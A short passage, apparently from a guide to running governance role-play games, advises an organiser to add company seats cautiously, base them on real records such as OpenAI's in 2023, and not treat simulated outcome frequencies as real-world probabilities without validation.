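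Forecasting needs the most caution. For each new seat, the organiser must guess at least a goal, a set of powers and some private information, so four company seats need about twelve guesses instead of the three needed for one. She should start with Version A and add a seat only when records of real companies, such as OpenAI's in 2023, give her something to base it on, and she should copy that company's voting rule and default. She should then run many short games with varied sheets and report how often each outcome occurred under each rule. Those frequencies can't be treated as real-world probabilities until someone has run the randomised comparison and checked the better version against decisions whose outcomes the players didn't know.
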